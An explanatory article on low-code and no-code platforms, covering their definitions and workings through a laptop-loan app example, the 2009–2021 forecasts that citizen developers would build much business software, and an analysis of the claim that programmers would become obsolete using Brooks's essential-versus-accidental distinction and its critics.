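# Low-code and no-code platforms in the 2010s: the prediction that developers would become obsolete, and what happened

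## What low-code and no-code platforms are and how they work

A low-code platform lets people build software applications mainly through visual design and settings, with hand-written code where these fall short. The user arranges screens, data tables and rules, and the platform turns them into a working program. A no-code platform works the same way but without any hand-written code. Companies use both mostly for business applications such as stock lists, holiday requests, course registrations and sales records. Well-known products include Mendix, OutSystems, Appian, Quickbase and Microsoft Power Apps.

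Through the 2010s, vendors sold these platforms to companies that wanted more software than their programmers could deliver. The platforms were meant to help professional developers finish sooner and to let citizen developers build applications without waiting for the professionals. The meaning of "citizen developer" has shifted, but here it covers employees outside the IT department who build applications for their own or others' use. Some people concluded from the promise to citizen developers that programmers would soon have little to do. Whether that was ever likely depends partly on which parts of the work the platforms took over and which they left to the user.

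Frank, Maier and Bock (2021), in *Low Code Platforms*, examined ten products in detail and found no definition, in industry or in the academic literature, that separates low-code platforms from other development tools. The fullest definition they found, from the market research firm Gartner, relied on "high-level programming abstractions", but they objected that most development systems offer these. The ten products shared only a few features. Each let users design screens and define data structures, and each had some kind of visual editor. All ten were older than the term "low-code".

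### Where the term came from

The term "low-code" comes from Forrester, an American market research firm. Its analysts Clay Richardson and John Rymer published *New Development Platforms Emerge for Customer-Facing Applications* in June 2014 (Serapicos, 2014, *New analyst report available!*). *Low-code development and model-driven engineering* (Di Ruscio, Kolovos and colleagues, 2022) traces the first use of the term to that report and reproduces its definition: platforms for delivering business applications rapidly, with "a minimum of hand-coding" and little upfront spending on setup, training and deployment.

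Rymer later explained that the two analysts wanted to name a way of behaving as much as a class of product. *Analyst gives the low down on low code* (Den Bleyker, 2016) reports an interview in which he described customers who picked whatever let them work very quickly. They wanted declarative tools, in which the builder states what should be true ("a loan has a due date") instead of spelling out the steps to make it true. They also wanted to start on their own, for little or no money, build something small and continue from there. The analysts considered calling this "no code" but dropped the idea because, in Rymer's words, "Nobody will believe it." He thought there was always code somewhere.

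Those first customers were largely professional teams. In *Forrester: Move Faster on App Development*, the journalist Murphy quoted the 2014 report's claim that hand-coding was too slow for the apps companies use to win and keep customers. Murphy also described the tension between marketers who wanted new apps and IT staff with shrinking resources. Richardson and Rymer were advising those IT departments on how to keep up. By 2016 Rymer was also talking about people who understood a business process and could develop software themselves, but he still wanted to reserve mission-critical projects for developers.

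The market was small at first. DevX's *The Rise of ‘Low-Code’ Development* reports that Richardson said at the time that minor vendors dominated it and that he expected IBM and Pegasystems to follow. As larger firms moved in, Forrester reworked the definition. The 2017 version, which Di Ruscio and colleagues also quote, specifies "visual, declarative techniques instead of programming" and adds that customers can begin at low or no cost and pay more as the platform becomes more valuable to their business. A good part of the definition therefore concerns terms of sale, which may be one reason Frank and colleagues could not find a technical boundary.

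The term "no-code" appears mostly in marketing material and analysts' reports, according to Hirzel's *Low-Code Programming Models* (2022). Di Ruscio and colleagues, who use "low-code" and "no-code" interchangeably, report that market analysts opposed treating no-code products as a separate segment. The distinction is still useful in practice because a builder who gets stuck on a low-code platform can write code, or find someone who can, whereas on a no-code platform the builder has to do without the feature or build that part elsewhere.

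### Telling the platforms apart from their neighbours

Ordinary programming means writing instructions as text in a language such as Java or Python. A low-code platform requires less of this text, but Hirzel argues that the result is still a program. The builder arranges elements on the screen that give the computer instructions to execute, and even no-code platforms need code underneath.

Programmers have long had visual tools too, so these alone do not distinguish low-code platforms. *Visual Studio*, a standard workbench for professional developers, includes a designer for laying out screens. *Securely extending and running low-code applications with C#* (2023) points out that this designer produces code which the developer then customises and joins to the rest of the program, while a low-code developer has little or no direct contact with source code. Hosting is another difference. Ruby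 on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, includes a generator that only writes the opening files of a web application. Di Ruscio and colleagues count such generators as low-code development but not as low-code platforms, because a platform also puts the finished app online and manages it afterwards.

Packaged software is at the other extreme. A company that buys a payroll package gets tables, screens and rules that the vendor has already designed, and can adjust them only through the settings provided. With a low-code platform, the company designs them itself. The difference is less clear when a platform provides a library of ready-made apps, as many do. Sahay, Indamutsa and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting the understanding and comparison of low-code development platforms*, observe that an app from Mendix's gallery might already be enough for some customers. A firm that installs one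 and changes nothing has in effect bought a package, though it can later build on the app by adding its own tables.

In *Low-Code Platforms Deliver Customer-Facing Apps Fast, But Will They Scale Up?*, Forrester analysts Rymer and Richardson (2015) described customers delivering apps ten times faster than by conventional methods, sometimes more. Their evidence is four cases, which is thin support, and they partly concede this in a note saying that precise comparisons are difficult to find. A health ministry delivered a patient administration system in five weeks, against an estimated three years with a package. A Spanish insurer built a web portal in 13 weeks, against an estimate of 2.7 years. Another insurer produced a first version in ten days of something that had been on a waiting list for two years. A call-centre operator cut the time for setting up a new client's software from four months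 to three weeks. Only this last case compares two actual durations, and the gain is roughly fivefold.

Spreadsheets are the closest alternative to low-code platforms and, for many purposes, their main competitor. Hirzel calls them the dominant low-code technique of the past. Frank and colleagues say that spreadsheets let non-programmers create small information systems, but consider them weak at keeping data correct, because a spreadsheet is a general-purpose grid that doesn't define what its rows represent. If one colleague types "J. Smith" and another types "Smith, John", the file has two entries for the same person. Di Ruscio and colleagues see a role for low-code platforms in building applications that would work better than a shared spreadsheet but cost too much to write and maintain by hand.

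Two cases test the limits of these distinctions. The first is a spreadsheet with macros, which are short programs that the spreadsheet runs on command. If an office lists its laptops in a spreadsheet, somebody might record a macro that drafts a message to everyone with an overdue machine. Hirzel would call this programming by demonstration, in which the system records a user performing a task and produces a program that can repeat it, and he counts it as low-code. If the same person types the macro instead, they have written ordinary code, quite possibly more than most Power Apps users ever will. Either way, the office has no low-code platform, because nobody has published an application with a fixed set of screens and different rights for different people. The data, formulas and layout sit side by side in one file, and a colleague who opens it to enter a date can usually delete a column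 by accident.

The second case is the no-code tool that accepts formulas. Two of the ten products that Frank and colleagues studied, Quickbase and TrackVia, give users no source code to edit. The most a user types is simple arithmetic or a condition such as "due date is before today", much as in a spreadsheet. By Hirzel's account such a formula is surely code, since a computer executes it, and he lists small formulas typed into a settings pane among the ordinary building blocks of low-code tools. Commercial usage is looser, and it seems reasonable to follow it here by calling a product no-code if each formula only fills in one setting, and low-code if users can write a procedure with its own steps. "No-code" therefore cannot mean "no programming", because users must still work out exactly what counts as overdue, for example.

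The label also describes the product, not how a particular person uses it. Mendix requires no code, as Sahay and colleagues say, but it supports extensions in Java, so it is a low-code platform even for someone who never uses Java. Eight of the products in Frank and colleagues' study open their code to varying degrees, and vendors market two of these, Bonita Studio and WaveMaker, only to professional developers. The study also found that the more code a platform lets people edit, the harder it is to use.

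### Building an app for laptop loans

A simple example is an app that a company's staff use to borrow laptops. According to Sahay and colleagues, builders usually set up the data first, then the screens, the rules and the links to outside services, and then publish the app. When they built a course-management system on several platforms, they found that builders can also start with the screens and attach the data later. The laptop app starts with the data, which is stored in three tables.

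| Table | Columns |
|---|---|
| People | name; email address; manager (a link to another row in People); role (staff or equipment desk) |
| Laptops | inventory number; model; in service (yes or no) |
| Loans | borrower (a link to People); laptop (a link to Laptops); first day; due date; status (waiting, approved or refused); returned on |

The builder creates the tables, names the columns and chooses a type for each one, such as text, date or link. Links keep entries consistent, which spreadsheet users must do themselves. A loan can link only to someone who has a row in the People table, so loans of the same machine cannot list one borrower as both "J. Smith" and "Smith, John", and a new email address needs to be entered in only one place. The platform sets up a database to match the tables. In Mendix, for instance, a component called the database connector creates the necessary structures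 and updates them when the builder changes a table, and the builder never sees the commands.

The builder then makes the screen, which needs a laptop picker, two date fields and a "Request" button, with a list of loans underneath. The builder drags these from a palette onto a blank page and connects each one to a column. The picker should offer only free laptops, so the builder adds a filter to show only those that are in service and have no waiting or approved loan with an empty "returned on" date. The platform draws the page in the browser and adds a row to Loans when someone presses the button.

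The approval rule is a small diagram that starts whenever a new loan appears. It checks whether the due date is more than 14 days after the first day. If so, the app sets the status to "waiting" and sends the borrower's manager a message with one button to approve and another to refuse. If not, it sets the status to "approved". A loan from 2 to 10 March lasts eight days, so it is approved immediately. One from 2 to 20 March lasts 18 days, so it goes to the manager. The builder draws the boxes, types the condition and writes the message. The platform starts the diagram at the right moment, keeps the request open until the manager answers, perhaps days later, and records the answer.

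The overdue reminder runs every morning at eight. The app finds loans with the status "approved", a due date before today and an empty "returned on" field, and emails each borrower. If the laptop due on 20 March has not come back, its borrower gets an email on the 21st and every morning after that until the equipment desk enters the return date. The builder sets the time, the condition and the text of the email, using a timer built into the platform.

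So far, somebody has to fill in the People table by hand, and it will go out of date when the next recruit joins. A connector, which is a ready-made link between a platform and another system, can copy names, addresses and managers from the company's personnel database every night. A second connector passes the messages to the email system. The platform handles the login and the rest of the technical communication with the other system. The builder still has to specify which field in that system corresponds to which column in the table, and Sahay and colleagues add that this involves reading the system's documentation to learn the format of its data.

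The "role" column determines each user's permissions. Staff may see their own loans and make requests, managers may answer the requests addressed to them, and only the equipment desk may see every loan and enter a return date. The builder sets these rules for each table and screen, and the platform enforces them as written, including any careless ones, whenever somebody signs in and tries to view or change data.

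After trying the app in a preview, the builder can publish it in a few clicks. The platform puts it on a server and gives it an address that colleagues can open. All eight platforms that Sahay and colleagues compared could publish to the cloud, and four could also publish to a company's own machines.

A developer coding the laptop app by hand would have to write or assemble the database commands, the page code, the login, the timer and the server, all of which the platform provides. Sahay and colleagues add that platforms also handle data integrity and spread traffic over several machines. They based their comparison mainly on the vendors' official material, along with their own trial, and they say they could see too little of how the platforms work internally to judge security or the efficiency of the code.

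A builder on a no-code platform still has to make the same decisions as a developer. The chief executive has no manager, so her request for a three-week loan will wait indefinitely unless the approval rule covers people without one. If two colleagues open the screen in the same minute, both will see laptop 14 as free, and the app will accept both requests unless it checks availability again when saving. The three tables contain no rule that a laptop can be lent to only one person at a time. The builder may well discover these problems after the app has gone live.

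### Interpreted models and generated code

The platform stores everything the builder arranged, from the three tables to the wording of the reminder, in a visual model. This is the description of an app's data, screens and rules that the platform turns into a running app. It need not look like a drawing. *Towards the interoperability of low-code platforms* (2024) gives the example of Oracle APEX, a low-code platform attached to Oracle's databases, which keeps an app's data model as an ordinary database and its screens and behaviour as rows in a special set of predefined tables. In such a system, the "Request" button is a row with a label and a position, and moving the button changes a value in that row.

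Platforms turn this description into a working app in two ways. Some interpret it with a runtime, software from the vendor that reads the visual model and carries it out while people use the app. Others translate the model into code in a language such as Java, then install and run that code. Of the eight platforms Sahay and colleagues compared, seven interpreted the model and one generated code.

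Mendix belongs to the first group. Its runtime works directly from the model, so nobody produces a Java program for laptop loans. In *Enterprise Runtime Architecture*, a guide for prospective customers, the company writes that "the model literally is the application". The runtime has a separate engine for each kind of thing the builder can draw, including data, pages and microflows, which is Mendix's name for diagrams of logic. When a member of staff presses "Request", the part of the runtime in the browser sends a message to the part on the server. The server looks up the button's microflow, carries it out box by box, saves the new loan in the database and sends the result back for the browser to display.

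Mendix defends this design by pointing to a difficulty with generated code that it calls the round-trip problem. Suppose the laptop app came from a generator, and a developer edited the resulting code so that the reminder skipped weekends. When the builder later adds a field to the screen and generates the app again, the new code overwrites the developer's edit or conflicts with it. An interpreted model avoids this because custom code stays in separate pieces that the model refers to. The builder can also look for faults in the diagram instead of in code that no person wrote. Mendix is arguing for its own product, but the problem is real.

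An interpreted app cannot run by itself. Mendix's *Runtime Server*, a page of the product's manual, states that every version of the platform has its own runtime, so the runtime for version 11.9.1 cannot run an app built for 11.9.0. It also states that running an app in production requires a licence, without which the server "goes to sleep after a couple of hours". The manual for Mendix 7, a much older version, has the same rule. A company that exported its visual model and stopped paying would have an exact description of its laptop app but nothing to run it on. This is one source of vendor lock-in, in which a customer has difficulty leaving a supplier because its app would have to be rebuilt to run elsewhere.

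People using the app would notice none of this. In *An Exploration of the ‘It’ in ‘It Depends’*, Overeem and Jansen (2017) call the two approaches functionally equivalent and say they differ in what they call quality characteristics. They also found no clear guidance for software architects who have to choose. Two years earlier, Rymer and Richardson had described a related trade-off between speed and control. Some platforms manage the whole application with their own engines for drawing screens and applying rules, which saves developers work but gives them little to adjust. Others rely on standard web servers and databases and translate the app's rules into code that developers can optimise. These platforms require people with the skills to use them and speed up only part of the project.

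Customers of a code-generating platform often do not own a program they can take elsewhere. In "full code generation", as *An Exploration of the 'It' in 'It Depends'* defines it, nobody changes the code by hand between generation and delivery, but the code may still depend on a framework or base library. If that library belongs to the vendor, the code is of limited use without it. The vendor may also withhold the code. According to *Low-code and no-code with BESSER to create and deploy smart web applications* (2026), which presents an open-source platform, the most popular and complete platforms are usually commercial, and their drawbacks include limited or no access to the generated code.

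Customers can keep the code only if they receive it, are free to run it without the vendor's software, and employ someone who can read and change it. WaveMaker goes further than most platforms in this direction. Frank and colleagues found that it keeps its data models and the corresponding source code synchronized, so a developer can edit either one and see the change in the other. It is also one of two products in their study that are not offered to citizen developers.

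## What was predicted about programmers, and the argument behind it

Between 2009 and 2021, Gartner and Microsoft forecast that citizen developers and low-code platforms would produce a large share of new business software. Several of the forecasters started from the worry that there were too few programmers to write all the software companies wanted. None of them said that companies would soon need few programmers, though some people took the forecasts to mean that.

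### The forecasts

At a conference in Orlando in October 2009, Gartner predicted that citizen developers would build at least a quarter of new business applications by 2014 (Taft 2009, *Gartner: ‘Citizen Developers’ to Deliver 25% of Apps by 2014*). Gartner (2011) repeated the figure and deadline in July 2011. It also predicted that by 2014 at least a third of companies without a formal policy on citizen developers would run into substantial problems with data, business processes and security.

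*Application Development Research Predicts Low-Code Tooling Takeover* (Ramel, 2019) quotes Gartner's prediction that low-code would account for more than 65% of "application development activity" by 2024. In November 2021, Gartner predicted that 70% of new applications would use low-code or no-code technologies by 2025, up from less than 25% in 2020 (Gartner, 2021). Salesforce, which sells such a platform, quoted the 70% figure in its publicity. Gartner had made a broader forecast in June 2021, that people who are not technology professionals would build 80% of all technology products and services by 2024 (Gartner, 2021).

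Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the company's forecast in a speech to partner companies in July 2019. CRN's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella’s 6 Key Statements At Inspire 2019* (2019) quotes him as saying that "500 million apps are going to get created in the next five years", more than in the previous 40 years. He does not give a source for the number in the quoted passage. Sixteen months later, Telangana Today's *Microsoft to develop over 500 million new apps in 5 years* (2020) repeated the number but restarted the five-year period. Its headline also said that Microsoft would develop the apps itself, whereas Nadella's forecast covered apps made by anyone in the world.

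| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Target year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Gartner, via Taft | Citizen developers will build at least 25% of new business applications | 2014 |
| July 2011 | Gartner | The same | 2014 |
| July 2019 | Microsoft, via CRN | People will create 500 million apps in five years | 2024 |
| August 2019 | Gartner, via Ramel | Low-code will account for more than 65% of application development activity | 2024 |
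| August 2019 | Gartner, via Ramel | Three-quarters of large enterprises will use at least four low-code tools | 2024 |
| November 2020 | Microsoft, via Telangana Today | More than 500 million new apps in five years | 2025 |
| June 2021 | Gartner | People who are not technology professionals will build 80% of technology products and services | 2024 |
| November 2021 | Gartner | 70% of organisations' new applications will use low-code or no-code technologies | 2025 |

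The percentages do not form a series, because each is a share of something different. In a count of new applications, a laptop-loan app has the same weight as a bank's payment system. In a measure of "activity", the payment system presumably has more weight, though the term is not defined in the sentence Ramel quotes and could refer to hours, money or projects. An application can also "use" low-code technology for only one approval form while developers write everything else by hand.

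### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The forecasts and the discussion around them contain four claims, any of which could be true even if the others were false: business staff will build more apps, companies will build more apps with low-code platforms, each app will need fewer developers, and there will be fewer developers.

Gartner's forecasts of 2009, 2011 and June 2021 were about who would build software. Its forecasts of August 2019 and November 2021 were about which tools would be used, so professional developers could have fulfilled both without any help from business staff, by moving from Java to a platform such as OutSystems. Gartner said in the 2019 report that large enterprises would use the tools for their IT departments' own development as well as for citizen development. Yet Ramel's article introduces the 18 vendors in that report as "leading the charge to unskilled dominance",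 a claim about people that the 65% figure does not support.

The claim that each app needs fewer developers is about development speed, such as the tenfold gains that Forrester's analysts reported in 2015. A company that needs half as much labour for each app can employ half as many developers or order twice as many apps, and the speed gain alone does not determine which it will do.

The claim that developers would become unnecessary appears in advertising and headlines, but in none of the forecasts in the table. Haacked's blog post *And Get Rid Of Those Pesky Programmers* (June 2009) makes fun of a vendor that promised to let business analysts build applications ten times as fast "without the need for programmers". That promise was about applications built with one product, not about the profession. *The Robots That Will Put Coders Out of Work*, a 2015 discussion on the technology forum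 Slashdot, came closer to the claim, though it was about automation and had little to do with business staff. One commenter was more worried about mass unemployment than about programmers, and another thought the premise flimsy.

The forecasters still expected professional developers to have plenty of work. Eric Knipp, the Gartner analyst behind the 25% figure, said in 2009 that citizen developers were suited to the departmental applications people were then making in Excel or Access. Knipp expected complex distributed applications to "remain in the hands of IT", while applications for a whole line of business would fall between the two and need careful management. Knipp wanted citizen developers to take on projects so that IT staff could work on harder ones. Nadella argued in 2019 that there would not be enough professional developers for 500 million apps, "so we need citizen developers",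 and described professionals building components on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for citizen developers to use in their apps.

In Gartner's press release of November 2021, its analyst Milind Govekar applied the word "obsolete" to the "silos" that separate application development, automation and integration within a company. In the same release, Gartner expected companies to create new technical roles, including site reliability engineers, who keep large systems running.

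### "The future of coding is no coding at all"

The best-known remark of this kind came from Chris Wanstrath, then chief executive of GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. He told GitHub's annual conference in 2017 that "the future of coding is no coding at all". Business Insider's *The CEO of GitHub, which caters to coders...* reports that he was complaining about typing, "a low-fidelity way of exchanging information with a system", and expected people to create software by speaking to a computer instead. He expected automation to take over the coding and leave people to work on strategy and design. The quotation sounds like a forecast for no-code platforms only when it is read without this context.

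Wanstrath told a room of programmers that programming is about thinking, not typing. On that view, somebody who designs software aloud is still a programmer. The new features GitHub announced that day were far more modest than the prediction, and included an automatic warning about known security flaws and a feed to help users find projects to join.

Wanstrath returned to the subject with the investor Peter Levine in a podcast published in June 2018. *The End (and Beginning) of Programming* (Levine and Wanstrath, 2018) suggests in its summary that code might come to an end, but also raises the question of how the world gets from 20 million programmers to a billion. Levine answers by redefining "programmer" to include everyone who manipulates data. Under that definition, the number of programmers could soar while people who write code for a living lost their jobs, so the podcast offers them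 little reassurance, though it doesn't predict their disappearance.

With 20 million programmers in the world, Nadella's 500 million apps in five years would come to about five per programmer each year. If most were as small as the laptop-loan app, a programmer with a good platform could build that many. The shortage Nadella described therefore depends on programmers being busy with other work, as most presumably were.

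### What counted as a citizen developer

Gartner changed its definition of "citizen developer" at least twice, which makes its forecasts about them hard to evaluate. In 2009, as Taft reports it, a citizen developer was someone who builds business software for other people to use and is "outside of the scope of enterprise IT" and its rules. By July 2011 it was an end user who does so with tools "sanctioned by corporate IT". Gartner kept the same percentage and deadline in its forecast despite this change.

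The undated entry in Gartner's glossary is looser still. It allows any tool that neither IT nor the business units actively forbid, and it includes people who build only for themselves. It also describes what they build as "application capabilities", which may be less than a whole application. They must be employees who report to a department other than IT, but they need no particular skill and don't have to spend a set amount of time building.

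Three invented cases show how much depends on the wording:

| Who builds the app | 2009 | 2011 | Glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst pays for an online platform with a department credit card and builds a tracker for colleagues; IT has no idea | Yes | No | Yes, unless somebody has banned the platform |
| A nurse builds a ward rota on the hospital's approved platform, under the IT department's rules | No | Yes | Yes |
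| A clerk builds a to-do tracker on an approved platform, for personal use | No | No | Yes |

In the same announcement as the 2009 definition, Knipp advised companies to govern citizen developers by setting criteria for permissible solutions and including their apps in the company's formal list of projects. Read literally, the definition would have excluded any builder whose employer took this advice. The 2011 wording fixed that but excluded shadow IT, the software that staff use or build without the IT department's knowledge. Shadow IT was a large part of what worried Gartner. Knipp warned in 2011 that people who built applications without IT's help might "fail miserably and create an unplanned burden for IT".

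By 2021 Gartner was also using a wider term, "business technologist", which Gartner (2021) defined in September as an employee outside the IT department who creates "technology or analytics capabilities" for internal or external use. According to the glossary, citizen developers are one kind of business technologist. In Gartner's survey, business technologists most often built analytics, so someone who prepares a sales dashboard may well belong to the group without making an app. The June 2021 forecast covered a still wider group. It listed citizen developers, data scientists and "AI systems that generate software" among the newcomers who would help build technology outside IT departments.

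The 25% forecast also lacks a baseline, because neither announcement gives the share at the time. If an Excel workbook counts as a business application, business staff may have passed 25% long before 2009. Otherwise, they may have been starting from almost nothing. Whether the forecast came true depends on how "builder" and "app" are defined, and different definitions can give nearly any answer.

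### Earlier versions of the same prediction

In February 2021, when Gartner (2021) forecast low-code sales of $13.8 billion for the year, the analyst Fabrizio Biscotti acknowledged that "low-code application development is not new". The hope of getting software without programmers is nearly as old as programming. Brooks (1986) observed in *No Silver Bullet* that people had been writing about "automatic programming" for almost 40 years. The phrase usually meant producing a program from a statement of the problem, but people applied it to different things over time. In the 1940s it referred to machinery for punching paper tape, and later to compilers, which translate a language such as Fortran into machine instructions. The computer scientist David Parnas, whom Brooks quotes, concluded that the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had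 at the time.

Compilers automated most of what a programmer of 1950 would have called programming. The people who had written machine instructions switched to Fortran, and employers kept hiring. *Enumerating full-time programmers* estimated that the United States had about 180,000 full-time programmers in 1973, well below earlier estimates, and recommended that educators ask whether so many programming courses made sense as job training. The doubts were based on a count of existing jobs, not on any new tool, but they look misplaced now, given how much the occupation grew in the following decades.

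A closer ancestor of low-code was the fourth-generation language, a type of language used from the 1970s to the 1990s in which the user states what data or report is wanted, not the steps to produce it. James Martin, a British consultant and author, compared these languages with a standard problem, which was to give a 6% raise to every engineer whose job ratings averaged 7 or better. His solution took about a dozen pages in COBOL, the usual business language of the day, and a page or two in Mark IV, an early fourth-generation product. Nicholas Rawlings recalled that Martin then asked for a version in NOMAD, another fourth-generation language, and that it took a single statement.

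With a saving that large, it was reasonable to ask whether the person giving the raises could write the statement. The Santa Fe railroad tried something similar with a product called MAPPER, reasoning that railway staff could learn MAPPER more easily than programmers could learn how a railway works. Salespeople for low-code platforms made almost the same argument 30 years later.

Martin set out the general prediction in *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982). The developer Simon Willison quotes its preface in a 2025 blog post named after the book. Martin wrote that computers had become cheaper than people, and that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking so fast that most computers would have to work "at least in part without programmers". This wording is much more cautious than the book's title. Martin expected programmers to resist the new languages because they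 would change the nature of their jobs, but he thought the languages were needed because programmers were in short supply. *The Challenge of "Increased Productivity"* (1981), published in the trade monthly EDP Analyzer, described the same conditions, with data-processing managers facing "a growing workload and a shortage of qualified development people". Nadella made the same argument in his 2019 speech, but about apps instead of computers.

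Fourth-generation languages found lasting uses in databases and reports. Programmers adopted some of them, notably SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and kept writing most other software in general-purpose languages. That history is a reason to be wary of the same prediction about low-code, but doesn't disprove it. Each generation of tools automated a real part of the work, and a later one might automate enough to make programmers obsolete.

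### The obsolescence argument

To get from easier tools to a world with little work for professional developers takes several steps, which the people who drew the conclusion seldom spelled out. A full version needs five premises:

1. Writing code is the main bottleneck in producing software.
2. Low-code and no-code platforms remove that bottleneck for most business applications.
3. Business staff will build those applications themselves.
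4. The applications can be maintained, scaled, connected to other systems and secured without programmers.
5. Demand for software will not grow enough to absorb the labour saved.

If all five hold, companies will need far fewer professional developers, at least for business software. The argument does not apply to people who write operating systems, games or the low-code platforms themselves.

Vendors and analysts mostly argued for the second and third premises. Gartner's 2019 report described low-code vendors as "increasingly replacing standard business application development in Java or .NET", the two main families of tools for hand-written business software. Govekar said in 2021 that the teams who use applications would assemble them. Microsoft made a similar promise when it launched PowerApps in November 2015. Fortune's *Microsoft Says PowerApps Will Solve Mobile Development Woes* (2015)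 reported, with the qualification "in theory", that people without technical skills could create applications with it.

Most of the predicted job losses would follow even without the third premise. If only professionals used the platforms, and they finished each app in a tenth of the time, nine in ten of them would no longer be needed if demand stayed flat. The third premise adds the possibility that none would be needed.

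Few people defended premise 4. Gartner's 2011 release promotes citizen development but devotes more space to its dangers than to its benefits. In it, Gartner recommended that IT departments supply the tools, provide guidance and monitor the results, which is all work for technical staff.

The forecasters' reasoning weakens premise 5. Knipp spoke in 2009 of "a vast expanse of departmental and situational projects" that IT had never had time for. Nadella expected more apps to be built in five years than in the previous 40. If companies have that much unmet demand, cheaper software should lead them to order much more of it.

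Let *s* be the share of the developers' labour that a platform removes from an average app. Each app then takes 1 − *s* of the labour it took before, so the same number of developers can build 1/(1 − *s*) times as many apps, and demand has to grow by that factor to keep them all employed. Demand has to double if the platform removes half the labour, and grow tenfold if it removes 90%. A mistake about the first premise therefore carries over into the fifth, because the smaller the part of the job that consists of writing code, the less new demand it takes to make up for automating it.

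### Whether writing code is the bottleneck

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM, gave the classic reason to think it is not. *No Silver Bullet* divides the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulties are part of software itself. A program is a set of interlocking concepts, including data, the relationships among the data, and procedures, and somebody has to work out exactly what these should be. The accidental difficulties come from the tools that happen to exist, such as awkward languages and slow machines. Brooks uses "accidental" in its old philosophical sense, meaning not part of a thing's nature.

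In the laptop-loan app, having to write database commands in a particular syntax is an accidental difficulty, which a low-code platform removes. The chief executive's lack of a manager and the double booking of laptop 14 are essential difficulties, which would remain even if the builder could produce the whole app instantly.

Brooks believed that the essential part was the larger one. The hard thing about software, he wrote, is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it", and syntax errors are "fuzz" compared with conceptual errors. He argued that clients do not know what they want and usually have not thought about the problem in enough detail. Even a request to make the new system work like the old paper one is too simple, he thought, because nobody ever wants exactly that.

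From this Brooks derived a limit on how much any tool can speed up software development. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of the total, a tool that eliminates it makes the whole job 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. A tool could therefore speed up development tenfold only if accidental work took up at least nine-tenths of the effort. Brooks doubted that it did, since earlier inventions had already removed the worst of it. High-level languages alone had made programmers at least five times as productive, by most observers' estimates. He concluded that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within the next decade.

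Low-code vendors promised such a tenfold improvement, and in some cases the limit seems not to have applied. The call-centre operator in Forrester's 2015 report cut the time for setting up a new client's software about fivefold, which on this arithmetic means that four-fifths of the work was removable. But the operator had set up software for many clients before and knew what each would need, so much of the essential work was already done. Brooks had allowed for such situations. He wrote that programs that generate other programs work well when a few parameters describe the problem, many methods of solving it are known, and there are explicit rules for choosing among them, as with sorting data. He could not see how the technique would extend to ordinary software, where such cases are the exception. Forms, tables and approvals may be one of the larger exceptions, which would explain why low-code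 platforms handle them well.

Brooks was less perceptive about drawing programs as diagrams. He wrote that nothing convincing had come of the idea, and added, "I am persuaded that nothing will." One of his reasons was that screens were too small, which is no longer true. Another was that programmers drew their flowcharts after writing the program, so the charts were useless for design. On a platform such as Mendix, the flowchart is the program, so the builder has to draw it first. Brooks's deeper objection has held up better. Software has no natural shape in space, and one diagram can show the order of events or the links between data but not everything at once. A builder can understand a diagram of the approval rule for laptop loans at a glance, but diagrams are not much help when 200 of them change the same tables.

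*No Silver Bullet* also supports letting business staff solve their own problems. Brooks thought the most powerful strategy for many organisations was to give office workers personal computers with good general-purpose programs, including spreadsheets, and "turn them loose". He noted that many of these people could not write a program but were adept at solving new problems with the machine. He also recommended building quick prototypes, because clients discover what they want only by trying something out. Low-code platforms are good for building prototypes, so they can help with the essential work as well as the accidental. But a prototype leaves out the exceptions and invalid inputs, and somebody has to deal with those before colleagues can depend on the app.

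A case from the early 1980s fits Brooks's account closely. EDP Analyzer (1983) described a team of business users who had built several small systems with tools from their company's "information center", a unit that helped staff do their own computing. They then started on a larger system for account analysis. The coding was easy, but the project was much harder than they expected. The system needed data security features, and because it might lead to bills for customers, internal auditors and the data-processing department had to examine it. The users did not object to these requirements, but they had not foreseen them. This is only one team, but the case is useful because the tools had removed the coding problem, which makes the remaining work easy to see.

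### The best reply to Brooks

Critics have attacked the distinction between essence and accident for decades. In *Biting the silver bullet*, Harel (1992) accepted most of Brooks's particular points but thought that he had missed promising developments that were too new to judge in 1986. According to lecture slides from Brooklyn College, Harel also complained that Brooks separated essence from accident too sharply, examined each proposed remedy on its own, and looked only ten years ahead. The complaint about separate remedies is relevant to low-code platforms because they combine several tools in one product, and several modest savings can add up to a large one. Brooks replied, according to the same slides, that he had if anything been too optimistic.

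The software engineer Dan Luu makes the more damaging objection in *Against essential and accidental complexity*. Luu uses two ordinary tasks at work to argue that the accidental share was enormous in 1986 and still enormous in 2020. One task was to collect and classify a large quantity of log files, which are records of computer activity. Modern languages, ready-made libraries and searchable advice made this at least ten times as fast as it would have been in 1986. Even so, nearly all the remaining effort was accidental, and if the logs had been more uniform, Luu would not have had to write any code after downloading them. The other task was a set of queries about the performance of the company's software, and Luu doubts that even 1% of that work was essential.

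Luu also argues that nobody can put a limit on the accidental share in advance, because people never attempt the jobs that current tools make too painful. Brooks asked how much computing power a programmer could use and concluded that thinking time would soon be what mattered. A decade later, some 5,000 people were working on Microsoft's Windows 2000 with tools so poor that they could merge only 100 changes on a good day. Better tools later removed most of that burden, which Brooks had not counted as removable because no project in 1986 suffered from it.

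Luu's argument is convincing against the idea that better tools could add little more. It is less convincing against Brooks's main claim, which was about any single invention in a single decade, because Luu's gains come from dozens of inventions over 34 years. Brooks expected steady work on many problems to produce a tenfold improvement eventually. The programming blog B-List defended him on similar grounds in 2023, conceding progress on the accidental difficulties, and even some on the essential ones, but maintaining that he had been right. Luu's tasks are also those of an engineer who already knows what question to ask, while someone building a business app often has to find that out from colleagues who disagree.

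Even if Luu is right about the proportions, premise 1 does not hold as stated, because writing code is only part of the accidental work in these examples. Most of that work is fetching data, coping with inconsistent formats and remembering the quirks of other people's software. A low-code platform takes over some of this as well, by setting up the server and the database, so a defender of the obsolescence argument could replace "writing code" with "everything the platform does for you". That version is more plausible but harder to establish, because it depends on how much work is left when a real company builds and runs an app, and the users in the 1983 case still had a good deal left to do.

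Luu's reasoning is hard to use in defence of the obsolescence argument, because if people avoid whole categories of work when the tools are too painful, they will start asking for that work once the tools improve. Luu's queries, for example, ran over a huge store of data about the company's own software. That project would have seemed absurd in 1986, but by 2020 it was work for an engineer. Having more accidental work to remove therefore strengthens premise 1 but makes premise 5 harder to believe.

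## Who used the platforms, and how much they built

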